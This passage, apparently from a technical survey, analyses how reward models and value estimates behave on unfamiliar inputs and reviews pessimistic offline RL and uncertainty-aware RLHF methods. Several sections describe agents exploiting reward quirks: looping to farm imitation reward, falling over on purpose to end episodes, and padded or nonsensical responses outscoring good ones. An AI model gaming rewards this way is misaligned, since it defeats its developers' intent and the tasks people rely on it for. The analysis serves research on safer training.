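With $K=10$ classes and a penalty of $c=4$ for a mistake, naming a class earns $(1-36)/10 = -3.5$ on average, the figure in Kang and colleagues' paper. Any penalty above 1/9 (about 0.11) would also have made abstaining the default. With a penalty of only 0.05, naming a class would earn +0.055 on average, and the agent would name a class even for a picture of television static. With two classes, the penalty has to exceed 1 to make abstaining the default.

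Classes in real data are seldom equally common. If one class makes up a share $p$ of the data, naming it earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive when $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$, or 80% for $c=4$. If 85% of the scans in a medical dataset show a healthy patient, answering "healthy" earns $0.85 - 0.6 = +0.25$ on average, so the default for an unreadable scan is to declare the patient healthy. That may be reasonable for a blurred scan from the same hospital, but an unfamiliar kind of scan could come from a group of patients in which disease is much more common.

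### Partial drift

Predictions don't have to reach the OCS before the agent changes its choice. Suppose the reward model predicts +0.9 for the best class on a clear photograph, which corresponds to a 98% chance of being right. As the photograph becomes stranger, let this prediction move in a straight line toward −3.5. After a fraction $t$ of the journey it is

$$0.9 - 4.4t$$

The prediction for abstaining stays at 0, because abstaining earned 0 in every training example. The two predictions are equal at $t = 0.9/4.4$, so the agent starts to abstain after about 20% of the drift. A predicted reward of 0 corresponds to an 80% chance of being right, the break-even accuracy for these payoffs.

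The size of the penalty determines how early the switch happens. The table repeats the calculation for ten equally common classes, starting each time from a 98% chance of being right.

| Penalty for a wrong class | OCS for naming a class | Break-even accuracy | Drift before abstaining wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.01 | 9% | never |
| 0.5 | −0.35 | 33% | 73% |
| 1 | −0.8 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | −3.5 | 80% | 20% |
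| 20 | −17.9 | 95% | 3% |

With a penalty of 0.5, the agent keeps naming classes through most of the drift, even though it eventually defaults to abstaining. It takes less drift to make the agent abstain on ambiguous photographs than on clear ones. Under a penalty of 4, if the best class starts with an 85% chance of being right, its predicted reward starts at only +0.25 and falls to zero about 7% of the way through the drift.

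The straight line is an idealisation, and scatter around it can stop the agent from abstaining. An agent that picks the highest of eleven predictions abstains only if the predictions for all ten classes are below zero. Suppose these ten predictions average −3.5 on a strange photograph, but each has an independent, normally distributed error. At least one will be above zero on 0.2% of such photographs if the standard deviation is 1, on 34% if it is 2, and on 73% if it is 3. A reward model's predictions can therefore revert on average while its agent still names a class most of the time.

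### Rewards recorded from past decisions

The figure of −3.5 also depends on where the rewards came from. Many datasets record only the reward of the action that someone took. For such data, Kang and colleagues define the OCS of an action as its average reward over the examples where it was chosen. If the recorded choices were random, those that named a class were right one time in ten, and the average is still −3.5.

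A skilled labeller leaves a different record. If the labeller named the right class 90% of the time, naming a class earned

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-4) = +0.5$$

A reward model that reverts to this average predicts +0.5 for naming a class and 0 for abstaining. Its agent therefore names a class when shown television static, although it has at most a 10% chance of being right. The model is applying the labeller's accuracy on ordinary photographs to meaningless images. The agent guesses by default, rather than abstaining, once the recorded accuracy passes 80%.

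A small amount of random data can restore the caution. If a share $m$ of the recorded choices came from this labeller and the rest were random, the average is $0.5m - 3.5(1-m) = 4m - 3.5$, which is negative when the labeller made less than 87.5% of the choices.

A careful labeller can make the default worse by abstaining on hard photographs. Suppose half the photographs are easy, half are hard, and a labeller is right on 98% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. If the labeller names a class for all of them, the overall accuracy is 74%, the average reward for naming a class is −0.3, and the default is to abstain. If the labeller abstains on every hard photograph, naming a class is right 98% of the time in the data, its average reward rises to +0.9, and the default is to guess.

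The averages can also differ between classes. If the labeller was right 95% of the time when answering "ship" and 70% when answering "cat", the averages are +0.75 for "ship" and −0.5 for "cat". The agent then calls every unrecognisable picture a ship by default.

Developers who know the correct class of each photograph can avoid this by filling in the rewards for actions that nobody took. This isn't possible for many other decisions. A bank, for example, never finds out whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan.

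### Classifiers that never learned to abstain

An ordinary classifier's OCS gives abstaining a probability of 0%, so an agent that picks the most probable label keeps taking risks no matter how far its predictions revert towards the OCS. Consistent with this, the classifiers that Kang and colleagues tested almost never abstained.

The classifier's output still contains the information a cautious agent needs. If the agent treats the OCS's 10% for each class as its chance of being right, the expected reward for naming any class under these payoffs is −3.5, the same as in the reward model. An agent that names a class only when its probability exceeds 80% would abstain. This caution comes from a rule that a designer added, which doesn't change the network's predictions.

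Another way to make a model cautious is to include "abstain" among the training labels, for instance on photographs too blurred for anyone to identify. With ten equally common classes, "abstain" becomes the most probable label under the OCS once it makes up more than 1/11, or about 9%, of the training data. This threshold doesn't depend on the payoffs, so if 15% of the labels are "abstain", the default is to abstain whether a mistake loses 4 points or 0.01.

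### Scores that all move to the same value

In the photograph game, abstaining wins because the predictions for different actions move toward different values. Suppose instead that every prediction moves the same fraction $t$ of the way toward one constant $m$:

$$f'(x)_a = (1-t)\,f(x)_a + t\,m$$

When every action's score moves a fraction $t$ of the way toward the same value, the gap between any two scores is multiplied by $1-t$, so its sign stays the same for $t<1$. For example, scores of 2.0, 1.2 and −0.5 that move 80% of the way toward 0.6 become 0.88, 0.72 and 0.38, and the agent makes the same choice as before. At $t=1$ all the scores are equal, and the choice depends on how the agent breaks ties.

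This matters for language reward models, which usually have one output and score responses one at a time. The photograph game's network has eleven outputs, each with its own OCS. A single-output model trained on numerical ratings has only one OCS, the average rating over all prompts and responses. The scores for "I don't know" and for a confident made-up answer therefore revert towards the same value. If an unfamiliar prompt makes all the scores revert equally, the reward model gives the agent no new reason to decline.

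However, scores can drift more for some responses than for others. "I don't know" is a familiar sentence even after a strange question, so its score may hardly move. Suppose the average rating is 0 and the reward model would score a confident answer 1.5 if the question were familiar. On the strange question, that score moves 90% of the way to the average and becomes 0.15. If "I don't know" scores 0.3, the agent declines to answer. If it scores −0.4 because raters disliked evasive replies, the agent gives the confident answer. The agent is therefore cautious only if the cautious response keeps its score and that score is above average.

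Reversion also raises the scores of bad responses. If a nonsensical response should score −2 but is so unusual that its score reverts to 0, it outscores every ordinary response with a score below 0. On a hard prompt, where all the ordinary responses are poor, the nonsensical response could get the highest score.

### The missing level in Bradley–Terry training

These examples assumed a numerical rating with a definite average. The scores of a reward model trained on comparisons have no definite average, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions imply the same preferences between responses. Adding 5 to all the scores for one prompt and subtracting 8 from all the scores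 for another would therefore leave the loss unchanged. Statisticians had met the same problem in ranking players and products. According to *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022), they usually fix the scores by imposing an external constraint.

The missing level matters if, as Kang and colleagues propose, the features of a strange input shrink and the bias terms determine the output. Squared-error training pushes the final bias toward a value that makes the average prediction right. Suppose a comparison-trained model computes its score as $r = w\cdot\phi + b$, where $\phi$ is the feature vector and $b$ the final bias. The loss sees only

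$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = w\cdot(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$$

The bias has cancelled, so its gradient is exactly zero. It keeps its starting value unless something other than the comparisons changes it, such as weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Training does change the biases in earlier layers, but the loss doesn't push their combined effect toward any average.

Two models with identical preferences among ordinary responses can therefore rank a strange response in opposite ways. Suppose the ordinary responses to a prompt have scores from 1 to 5 in model A and from −5 to −1 in model B, with the same gaps between them. A response whose features have vanished gets 0 in both, which makes it the worst available response in model A and the best in model B. No comparison between ordinary responses could tell the two models apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the related point that a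 reward model's extrapolation beyond its labelled data is learned rather than observed.

Developers often set the level by other means. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes an extra loss term that imposes a Gaussian prior with mean zero on the scores. The term was meant to stop the scores from fluctuating during training, but it also keeps the scores of familiar responses near zero, so a strange response with a score of 0 would fall in the middle of the range. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a simpler adjustment for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. After training the reward model, the developers added a constant so that responses written by human labellers had an average score of 0.

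Adding a constant to every score after training doesn't change whether a strange response outscores a familiar one, but it can change what a system does if the system compares scores with a fixed threshold. Suppose a chatbot declines whenever its best response scores below 0. If the scores for a strange prompt all settle at 2.3, the chatbot answers. If a developer had subtracted 3 from every score, they would settle at −0.7 and the chatbot would decline. Someone has to choose the threshold using information other than the comparisons the reward model was trained on.

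### The default under a KL penalty

Tied scores have a definite consequence when a language model trains with a KL penalty, the charge for departing from the reference policy. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

$$\pi_{\text{best}}(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{z}\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}}$$

where the prompt is fixed and the sum over all possible responses $z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula takes each response's probability under the reference policy and multiplies it by a factor that grows with its reward.

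If every response to a prompt has the same reward, the reward factors cancel against the normalising sum, leaving exactly the reference policy. This also follows from the objective, because a constant reward leaves only the penalty to minimise, and the penalty is zero only at the reference policy. The value of the constant has no effect, so it does no harm here that Bradley–Terry training leaves the reward level undetermined.

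Suppose the reference policy answers a question with "I don't know" 30% of the time and guesses 70% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the reward model scores "I don't know" one point higher than a guess, the best policy says it 76% of the time. If reversion shrinks the gap to 0.1, the figure drops to 34%, and with no gap it is 30%. Reversion therefore removes the extra caution that the reward model had added to the reference policy.

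The size of $\beta$ matters because the formula divides the gap by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a gap of 0.1 has the same effect as a gap of 1 had before, and the policy again answers "I don't know" 76% of the time. When the penalty is weak, small leftover differences, including errors, therefore determine the behaviour. Best-of-N sampling has a similar default. If all N responses tie and the system picks one at random, its output has the same distribution as a single draw from the reference policy.

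This default is only as safe as the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives dangerous instructions in 5% of its responses to a certain kind of request, and reinforcement learning reduces this to 0.1% on familiar requests. Where the reward model returns a constant, the best policy goes back to 5%.

The formula also describes an ideal policy that can adjust to each prompt separately. A real language model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on familiar prompts will also change its responses to unfamiliar ones. This could carry good or bad behaviour over to prompts where the reward model is uninformative.

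To make a policy safer than the reference policy on strange prompts, a designer needs a reward that favours safe responses to those prompts. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model gives a single score with no measure of uncertainty. They consider models that predict a distribution of rewards. If that distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, their pessimistic rule replaces the reward with $\mu - \sigma^2/(2\beta)$.

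In the example above, suppose both responses have a mean reward of 0, with a variance of 1 for the guess and 0 for "I don't know". With $\beta = 0.5$, the guess's adjusted reward is −1 and the policy gives "I don't know" 76% of the time. If both responses had the same variance, the adjustments would cancel and the policy would match the reference.

### Constant rewards over many steps

In a task with many steps, an agent's choices can affect how many rewards it collects, so even a constant reward can influence its behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies each later reward by a further factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. A constant reward $r$ on every step, continuing forever, adds up to

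$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \cdots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a constant reward of 0.1 per step is worth 10, and one of −0.1 is worth −10. The agent normally receives no further reward once the episode ends, so it will prolong the episode as long as it can if the constant reward is positive, and end it as soon as it can if the reward is negative.

Whether ending or prolonging an episode is cautious depends on what ends it. If the predicted reward is a negative constant, a delivery robot that can end its episode by parking would park, but a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls over would fall on purpose. If the constant is positive, the walking robot would try to stay upright, but the delivery robot might keep driving around without delivering the parcel.

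Researchers have studied these effects in adversarial imitation learning. A discriminator network learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for actions that look like the expert's. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that the action came from the expert. This reward is never negative.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, give an example with a start, a midpoint and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the midpoint to the goal. Another policy goes to the midpoint, back to the start, to the midpoint again and then to the goal. For this looping policy, the ideal discriminator gives each step to the midpoint a probability $D$ of 1/2 of coming from the expert, and the step to the goal a probability of 2/3. Under the reward $-\ln(1-D)$, those steps earn 0.69 and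 1.10, and the step back earns 0. At a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, the direct route totals 1.78 and the loop totals 2.44, so the agent earns more by looping than by imitating the expert. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls this effect survival bias.

Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a constant reward, using an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 for every action, which made the reward 0.69 on every step. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose own reward includes a bonus for surviving. Without any information about the expert, it learned to collect about 1,000 points per episode, roughly a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that directly copied the expert's actions. The experiment shows how much behaviour a constant reward can produce, but it is not evidence of reversion,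 because the constant came from a network that had never been trained.

The same positive bias was harmful when the task was to finish quickly. With 600 human demonstrations and the usual treatment of episode endings, a simulated robot arm completely failed to learn to reach a block. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by having the discriminator also learn a reward for the state after an episode ends, which the usual method sets to zero. If that reward and the reward for continuing reverted to the same constant, ending and continuing would be worth the same.

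Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Kostrikov and colleagues note that some reward formulas give mostly negative rewards early in training, when the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, and that agents often learn to end their episodes early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) warns that when an episode can end in several ways, heavy penalties may lead an agent to seek the quickest ending instead of completing the task.

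### Reward shifts in value-based learning

*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes another way in which a constant affects caution. It studies value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network estimates an action's Q-value, the total discounted reward that follows it. If the rewards never end, adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises every correct Q-value by $b/(1-\gamma)$ and leaves the best policy unchanged. If some actions end the episode, the constant favours or penalises those actions, as before.

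Sun and colleagues argue that the constant still changes learning, because a new network's estimates start near zero. Suppose two actions that appear in the data have correct Q-values of 10 and 6. Adding 8 to every reward at $\gamma=0.99$ changes these to 810 and 806, and training raises their estimates to about those values. If the estimate for an action missing from the data stays near zero, the agent avoids that action and sticks to familiar ones. Subtracting 8 from every reward instead gives −790 and −794, so the untried action looks best and the agent explores.

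This argument holds only if the estimate for an unfamiliar action stays near its starting value. If predictions revert to the OCS, the estimate would instead move toward the average of the training targets. In the example, that average is 8 before the shift, 808 after a positive shift and −792 after a negative shift. The untried action ranks between the two familiar actions in all three cases, so the shift doesn't change how cautious the agent is. The two hypotheses therefore predict different outcomes from the same experiment.

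Sun and colleagues' results favour their account. They trained agents on fixed datasets of 10,000 recorded steps, using two existing algorithms that learn without further trial and error. Across ten runs per setting, positive shifts improved performance and negative ones made it worse. A shift of 8 worked well in most tasks, but one task did better with a shift of 1 and another with a shift of 50. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that there is not yet a theory for choosing the constant.

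Survival bias could explain part of the improvement. The tasks included Hopper and Walker, two simulated robots whose episodes normally end when they fall. If the algorithms assigned the state after a fall a value of zero, as is usual, adding 8 to every reward also gave the robots an incentive to stay upright. An experiment with fixed-length episodes would separate this effect from that of the network's starting values.

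Sun and colleagues' assumption that estimates stay near zero far from the data is exactly true when the agent stores its values in a table, because the entry for an untried action never changes. For neural networks, they call the assumption mild and argue that some distant inputs will always have estimates near zero. This is much weaker than claiming that the estimate will be near zero for any unfamiliar action the agent considers. Kang and colleagues tested only single decisions and left Q-learning and other many-step methods to future work.

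## Guarantees for agents built to be pessimistic

Designers can deliberately lower the scores of uncertain actions instead of relying on where a network's predictions happen to drift. They can then prove, under stated conditions, how much reward the agent can lose. These proofs cover the third meaning of "conservative", caution by design.

### The lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is an estimated reward minus a multiple of the uncertainty in the estimate:

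$$\text{LCB}(a) = \hat r(a) - \kappa\,u(a)$$

Here $\hat r(a)$ is the estimated reward of action $a$, $u(a)$ is a measure of uncertainty such as the standard error, and $\kappa$ sets how cautious the agent is. The agent takes the action with the highest bound.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) explains why an agent that learns from a fixed dataset needs a pessimistic correction. Suppose one action has a true average reward of 1 and appears 100 times in the data, while ten other actions have a true average of 0 and appear once each. If individual rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the good action is accurate to about 0.1, but the other estimates can easily be wrong by 1 or more. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about 82% of the time.

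With $\kappa=2$, the penalty is 0.2 for the good action and 2 for each of the others, and the agent now picks a bad action less than 3% of the time. Without the penalty, the agent tends to choose actions whose values were overestimated by chance, because the same data determine both the errors in the estimates and the choice. Jin and colleagues call this problem spurious correlation.

### The guarantee for learning from fixed data

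Offline reinforcement learning is learning from recorded decisions with no chance to try anything new. Jin and colleagues subtract a penalty $\Gamma$ from the estimated value of each action in each state. Their Theorem 4.2 assumes that, with high probability, the estimation error is no larger than $\Gamma$ for every state and action at once. The agent's loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ over $H$ steps is then at most

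$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big]$$

where $s_h$ and $a_h$ are the state and action at step $h$ when the best policy is in control.

For a single decision, the proof fits on one line. Let $a^*$ be the best action and $\hat a$ the agent's choice:

$$r(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat r(\hat a)-\Gamma(\hat a) \;\geq\; \hat r(a^*)-\Gamma(a^*) \;\geq\; r(a^*)-2\Gamma(a^*)$$

The outer inequalities hold because no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. The middle one holds because the agent chose the action with the highest penalised score.

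The guarantee depends only on the uncertainty about the best policy's actions. The data can lack any information about thousands of bad actions without weakening the guarantee, but they must cover what the best policy does. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.05 at each step of the best policy's path limits the loss to 1. A penalty of 1 at each step gives a limit of 20, which is useless because the largest possible loss is 10.

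The guarantee therefore depends mainly on how well the data cover the best policy's path. If $K$ recorded episodes cover that path well enough, the loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so four times as much data halves it. Jin and colleagues prove this for problems in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of known features. They also prove that no other method can do much better in the worst case. *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* cites a related result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that also relies on partial coverage and applies to problems small enough to store in a table.

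The linear assumption also gives a valid penalty. In the simplest case, where every action has its own feature, the penalty is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$ for an action that appears $n$ times in the data. An action that never appears gets ten times the penalty of one that appears 99 times.

The theorem places almost no conditions on how the data collector chose actions, but the recorded rewards and transitions must come from the environment in which the agent will act. If a factory fits its robot with a different gripper, the old records still contain thousands of successful grasps, so the penalty for those grasps stays small even though the estimates may now be wrong. The guarantee therefore covers only one kind of distribution shift, in which the agent considers actions that are rare in the data but the environment stays the same.

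### Conservative Q-learning

Q-learning trains the estimate for each action toward the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. A fixed dataset may contain no examples of that next action, and its estimate may be too high. The error then spreads to earlier states, and the agent cannot correct it by trying the action.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the training loss:

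$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\Big)$$

The term lowers the estimates for actions that the policy $\pi$ favours and raises them for actions that are common in the data. When the estimates are stored in a table, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$Q(s,a)=T(s,a)-\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a|s)}-1\right)$$

where $T$ is the value that ordinary training would have reached. An action loses value if the policy chooses it more often than the data do, and gains value if the policy chooses it less often.

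The following example has a single decision with $\alpha=0.5$ and no sampling error.

| Action | Share in the data | Share under the policy | True value | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 5 | 5.44 |
| B | 10% | 90% | 6 | 2.00 |
| Policy's average | | | 5.90 | 2.34 |

The estimated average for the policy is below its true value, as Theorem 3.2 in the paper guarantees. The estimate for A is above its true value, so the method does not keep every individual estimate below the true value. A simpler version without the term that raises estimates gives 4.94 for A and 1.50 for B, both below their true values, but the policy's estimated average falls further, to 1.84. Kumar and colleagues prefer the version with both terms because training a policy mostly requires a lower bound on its average.

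With limited data, $\alpha$ must be large enough to outweigh sampling error. The analysis also assumes that every action has some chance of appearing in each recorded state. If an action never appears, the formula divides by zero, and its table entry would fall without limit. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to linear models and very wide networks.

The bound applies only to states in the dataset. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the trained policy may encounter other states in use. In those states, the agent depends on how the network extrapolates, and the estimates are not guaranteed to be low.

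In experiments, conservative Q-learning underestimated the policy's value on all three tasks where this was checked, while the alternatives, including ensembles, tended to overestimate it. The largest gains came from datasets that mixed good and bad behaviour. For a simulated walking robot with a mixture of random and expert data, the method scored 91.1 on a normalised scale, and none of the five alternatives scored above 2.7. On purely expert data for another robot, it scored 104.8, while simply copying the expert's behaviour scored 107.0.

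### An effective reward for uncertain reward models

For language models, Hahami and colleagues derive their pessimistic rule from an imagined opponent. The reward model believes that the reward of a response follows a distribution $p$. The opponent replaces $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$ but pays a price for each departure from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total that the opponent can reach:

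$$\tilde r=\min_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

To solve this, define $Q^*(r)=p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, where $Z=\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r=-\beta\log Z-\beta\log\frac{Q^*(r)}{p(r)}$. Substituting this into the bracket turns it into

$$-\beta\log Z+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^*)$$

The divergence is never negative and equals zero when $Q=Q^*$, so the minimum is

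$$\tilde r=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation is $e^{-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$, which gives $\tilde r=\mu-\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. With $\beta=1$, a response with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 gets 2 − 4/2 = 0. It ranks below a response with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, which gets 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875.

The designer has to choose to guard against the worse possibilities, because uncertainty alone doesn't require this caution. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian formula with the opposite sign, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which treats uncertainty as a bonus. It scores the uncertain response higher, at 4 compared with 1.125 for the other.

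Developers often estimate the distribution with an ensemble, a group of separately trained reward models that score the same response. The effective reward is close to the ensemble's average score when $\beta$ is very large, and close to its lowest score when $\beta$ is near zero. The Gaussian shortcut can give a reward far below any model's score. If eight models give a response 3 and two give it −1, the mean is 2.2 and the variance is 2.84. At $\beta=0.25$, the exact formula gives −0.60, but the shortcut gives −3.49.

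Because $\tilde r$ is a minimum over all distributions, the true average reward is at least $\tilde r-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|p)$ when $Q$ is the true distribution. This bound is informative only if the reward model's beliefs are close to the truth. For example, if the model believes that a nonsensical response has mean reward 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the true mean is −3 with the same standard deviation, then at $\beta=1$ the effective reward is 1.995 and the divergence is 1,250. The lower bound on the true average reward is then about −1,248.

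### The worst case over possible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies pessimism to an agent's beliefs about its whole environment. The idealised agent considers a countable set of world models that each predict observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It assigns each model a probability and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.

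At each step, the agent selects models from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds a chosen threshold $b$. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. Suppose three models have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A familiar plan is worth 0.5 in all of them, and a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With $b=0.85$, the agent considers only the first two models and chooses the new plan, whose worst case is 0.8. With $b=0.95$, it includes the third model and chooses the familiar plan.

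A pessimistic agent would seldom explore, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe. The agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor from its current beliefs and computes the value of following that mentor. It asks the mentor to act if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.9, the agent's is 0.3, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks 30% of the time. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

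Unlike abstaining in the photograph game, asking lets the agent learn from the mentor's action. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking approaches zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, and the agent comes to choose the better action more than half the time at every level of pessimism.

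Their main safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-b}{w(\mu_E)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, although the mentor might. Here $\mu_E$ is a world model that matches the real world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever, and $w(\mu_E)$ is the probability that the agent gives this model at the start. The paper writes $w(\mu_E)$ as a product of two terms.

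The proof works because no observation can distinguish $\mu_E$ from the real world before $E$ happens. If $b$ is high enough, the agent therefore keeps $\mu_E$ among the models it considers, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent either finds a plan with a positive worst-case value or asks the mentor. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or even know that $E$ is dangerous.

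The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The set of world models includes the true one and every other model within a chosen limit on computing time and memory.
- A program within a related limit can tell whether a given action causes $E$.
- Real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, so the zero reward in $\mu_E$ is worse than anything that actually happens.

The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If the agent initially gives $\mu_E$ a probability of one in a million, a 99% guarantee needs $b=0.99999999$. Cohen and Hutter suggest that an initial period under the mentor's control could raise the probability the agent gives to the true model, and therefore to $\mu_E$. They also say that the general agent is intractable. Their performance results describe only the long run and don't limit how long learning takes.

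Other researchers have studied learners that ask for help, but under narrower conditions. Cohen and Hutter cite algorithms going back to 1997 that consult a mentor when uncertain, and a 2019 result by Kosoy, who bounded the loss of an agent with an expert mentor in environments where some mistakes are irreversible. Kosoy's result requires a finite set of models that includes the true one. Cohen and Hutter are wary of relying on a mentor who only watches and intervenes, because someone who would never accidentally cause a disaster may still fail to recognise the steps that lead to one.

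### Uncertainty away from the training data

A pessimistic agent is only as cautious as its uncertainty estimates make it. In the one-line proof for a single decision, the first inequality requires a valid penalty for whichever action the agent chooses, including one unlike anything in the data. If a strange response's score is 3 points too high and its penalty is only 0.2, the agent may well choose it. Kumar and colleagues report that methods based on uncertainty estimates had generally performed poorly in offline learning because they need very accurate estimates.

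Reversion could make an ensemble's agreement misleading. Suppose five reward models trained on numerical ratings all revert to the average rating, 0, on a nonsensical response. They agree perfectly, so the effective reward includes no penalty for disagreement. A poor but ordinary response with a mean of −0.5 and some disagreement would then get a lower effective reward than the nonsensical one. A Gaussian process behaves differently because its standard deviation rises away from the data. Models trained on comparisons have the further problem that their score levels are arbitrary, so developers must align those levels before a difference between two models' scores can indicate uncertainty.

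Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict a range for each reward and then adjust the ranges on held-out examples. With 999 held-out examples and a target of 90%, the method makes the ranges wide enough to contain at least 900 of the true rewards. If a new example from the same distribution is added and all 1,000 are ranked by difficulty, the new one is equally likely to take any place, so its range contains its true reward at least 90% of the time.

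The 90% target is an average over all examples. If strange responses made up 5% of the total, the ranges could meet the target while being right for 95% of ordinary responses and none of the strange ones. Pan and colleagues prove a stronger guarantee for individual responses, but it holds only in the limit of infinite calibration data and only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones.

Both guarantees assume that new responses resemble the calibration examples. Reinforcement learning undermines this assumption by changing the policy that generates the responses. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that severe distribution shift during this training may make the ranges unreliable. Reversion would help here because the OCS for their loss is the set of quantiles of all training rewards. A model that reverted to it would predict a wide range, which would correctly reflect its uncertainty.

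The experiments mostly test reward prediction on held-out parts of familiar datasets. On HelpSteer, a collection of rated responses, the model explained 54% of the variation in ratings for the half of the examples it was most certain about. A baseline without uncertainty estimates explained 36% for a random half. This shows that the ranges can be used to rank familiar examples by reliability, but the ranges weren't tested on responses from a policy that has moved far from the data.

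Pan and colleagues use the ranges to reduce the influence of uncertain responses during policy training, instead of subtracting a penalty. In their example, a good response scores 8, a padded and confusing one scores 20, and the average of four responses is 9. Standard training compares each score with the average, so it encourages the padded response (+1.66) and discourages the good one (−0.15). If the padded response has a noise variance of 100 and the others have 1, the new formula reduces +1.66 to about +0.40. The good response drops slightly to about −0.22, because the formula still compares it with an average that includes the padded response's misleading 20.

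*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) builds pessimism into direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The method divides the data into parts and trains one policy on each. Apart from an adjustment for each policy, a response's final probability is proportional to the lowest probability that any of them gives it, so the method favours responses that are likely under all the policies.

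For a single prompt, they measure coverage of the best policy by

$$C^*=\sum_a\frac{\pi^*(a)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a)}$$

If the best policy always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, $C^*$ is 10. Ordinary DPO depends on the largest such value for any policy. A single response that appears once in a million would raise that value to at least a million, even if the response is bad. With pessimism, the loss depends on $C^*$ instead of that maximum, and it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons.

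The proof covers only the tabular case, in which the policy can set the probability of each response separately. The bound also grows with the number of possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, so the bound is too large to be useful for an actual chatbot. Barla and colleagues leave open the general case when the data distribution is unknown. In their experiments with language models, the method beat ordinary DPO, but dividing the data among too many policies made the results worse for two of the models.

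They also suggest a way for the system to abstain when the policies disagree. Their exact sampling procedure draws a response from one policy and accepts it with a probability that depends on the others. If the policies agree well enough for the procedure to accept half of all draws, ten draws will almost certainly produce an answer. If it accepts one in 1,000, a 99% chance of an answer requires about 4,600 draws. The system could reply "I do not know" after a fixed number of rejected draws. This would work on unfamiliar questions only if the policies disagree on them, and policies that all start from the same reference model might share its mistakes.

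### The cost of avoiding the unfamiliar

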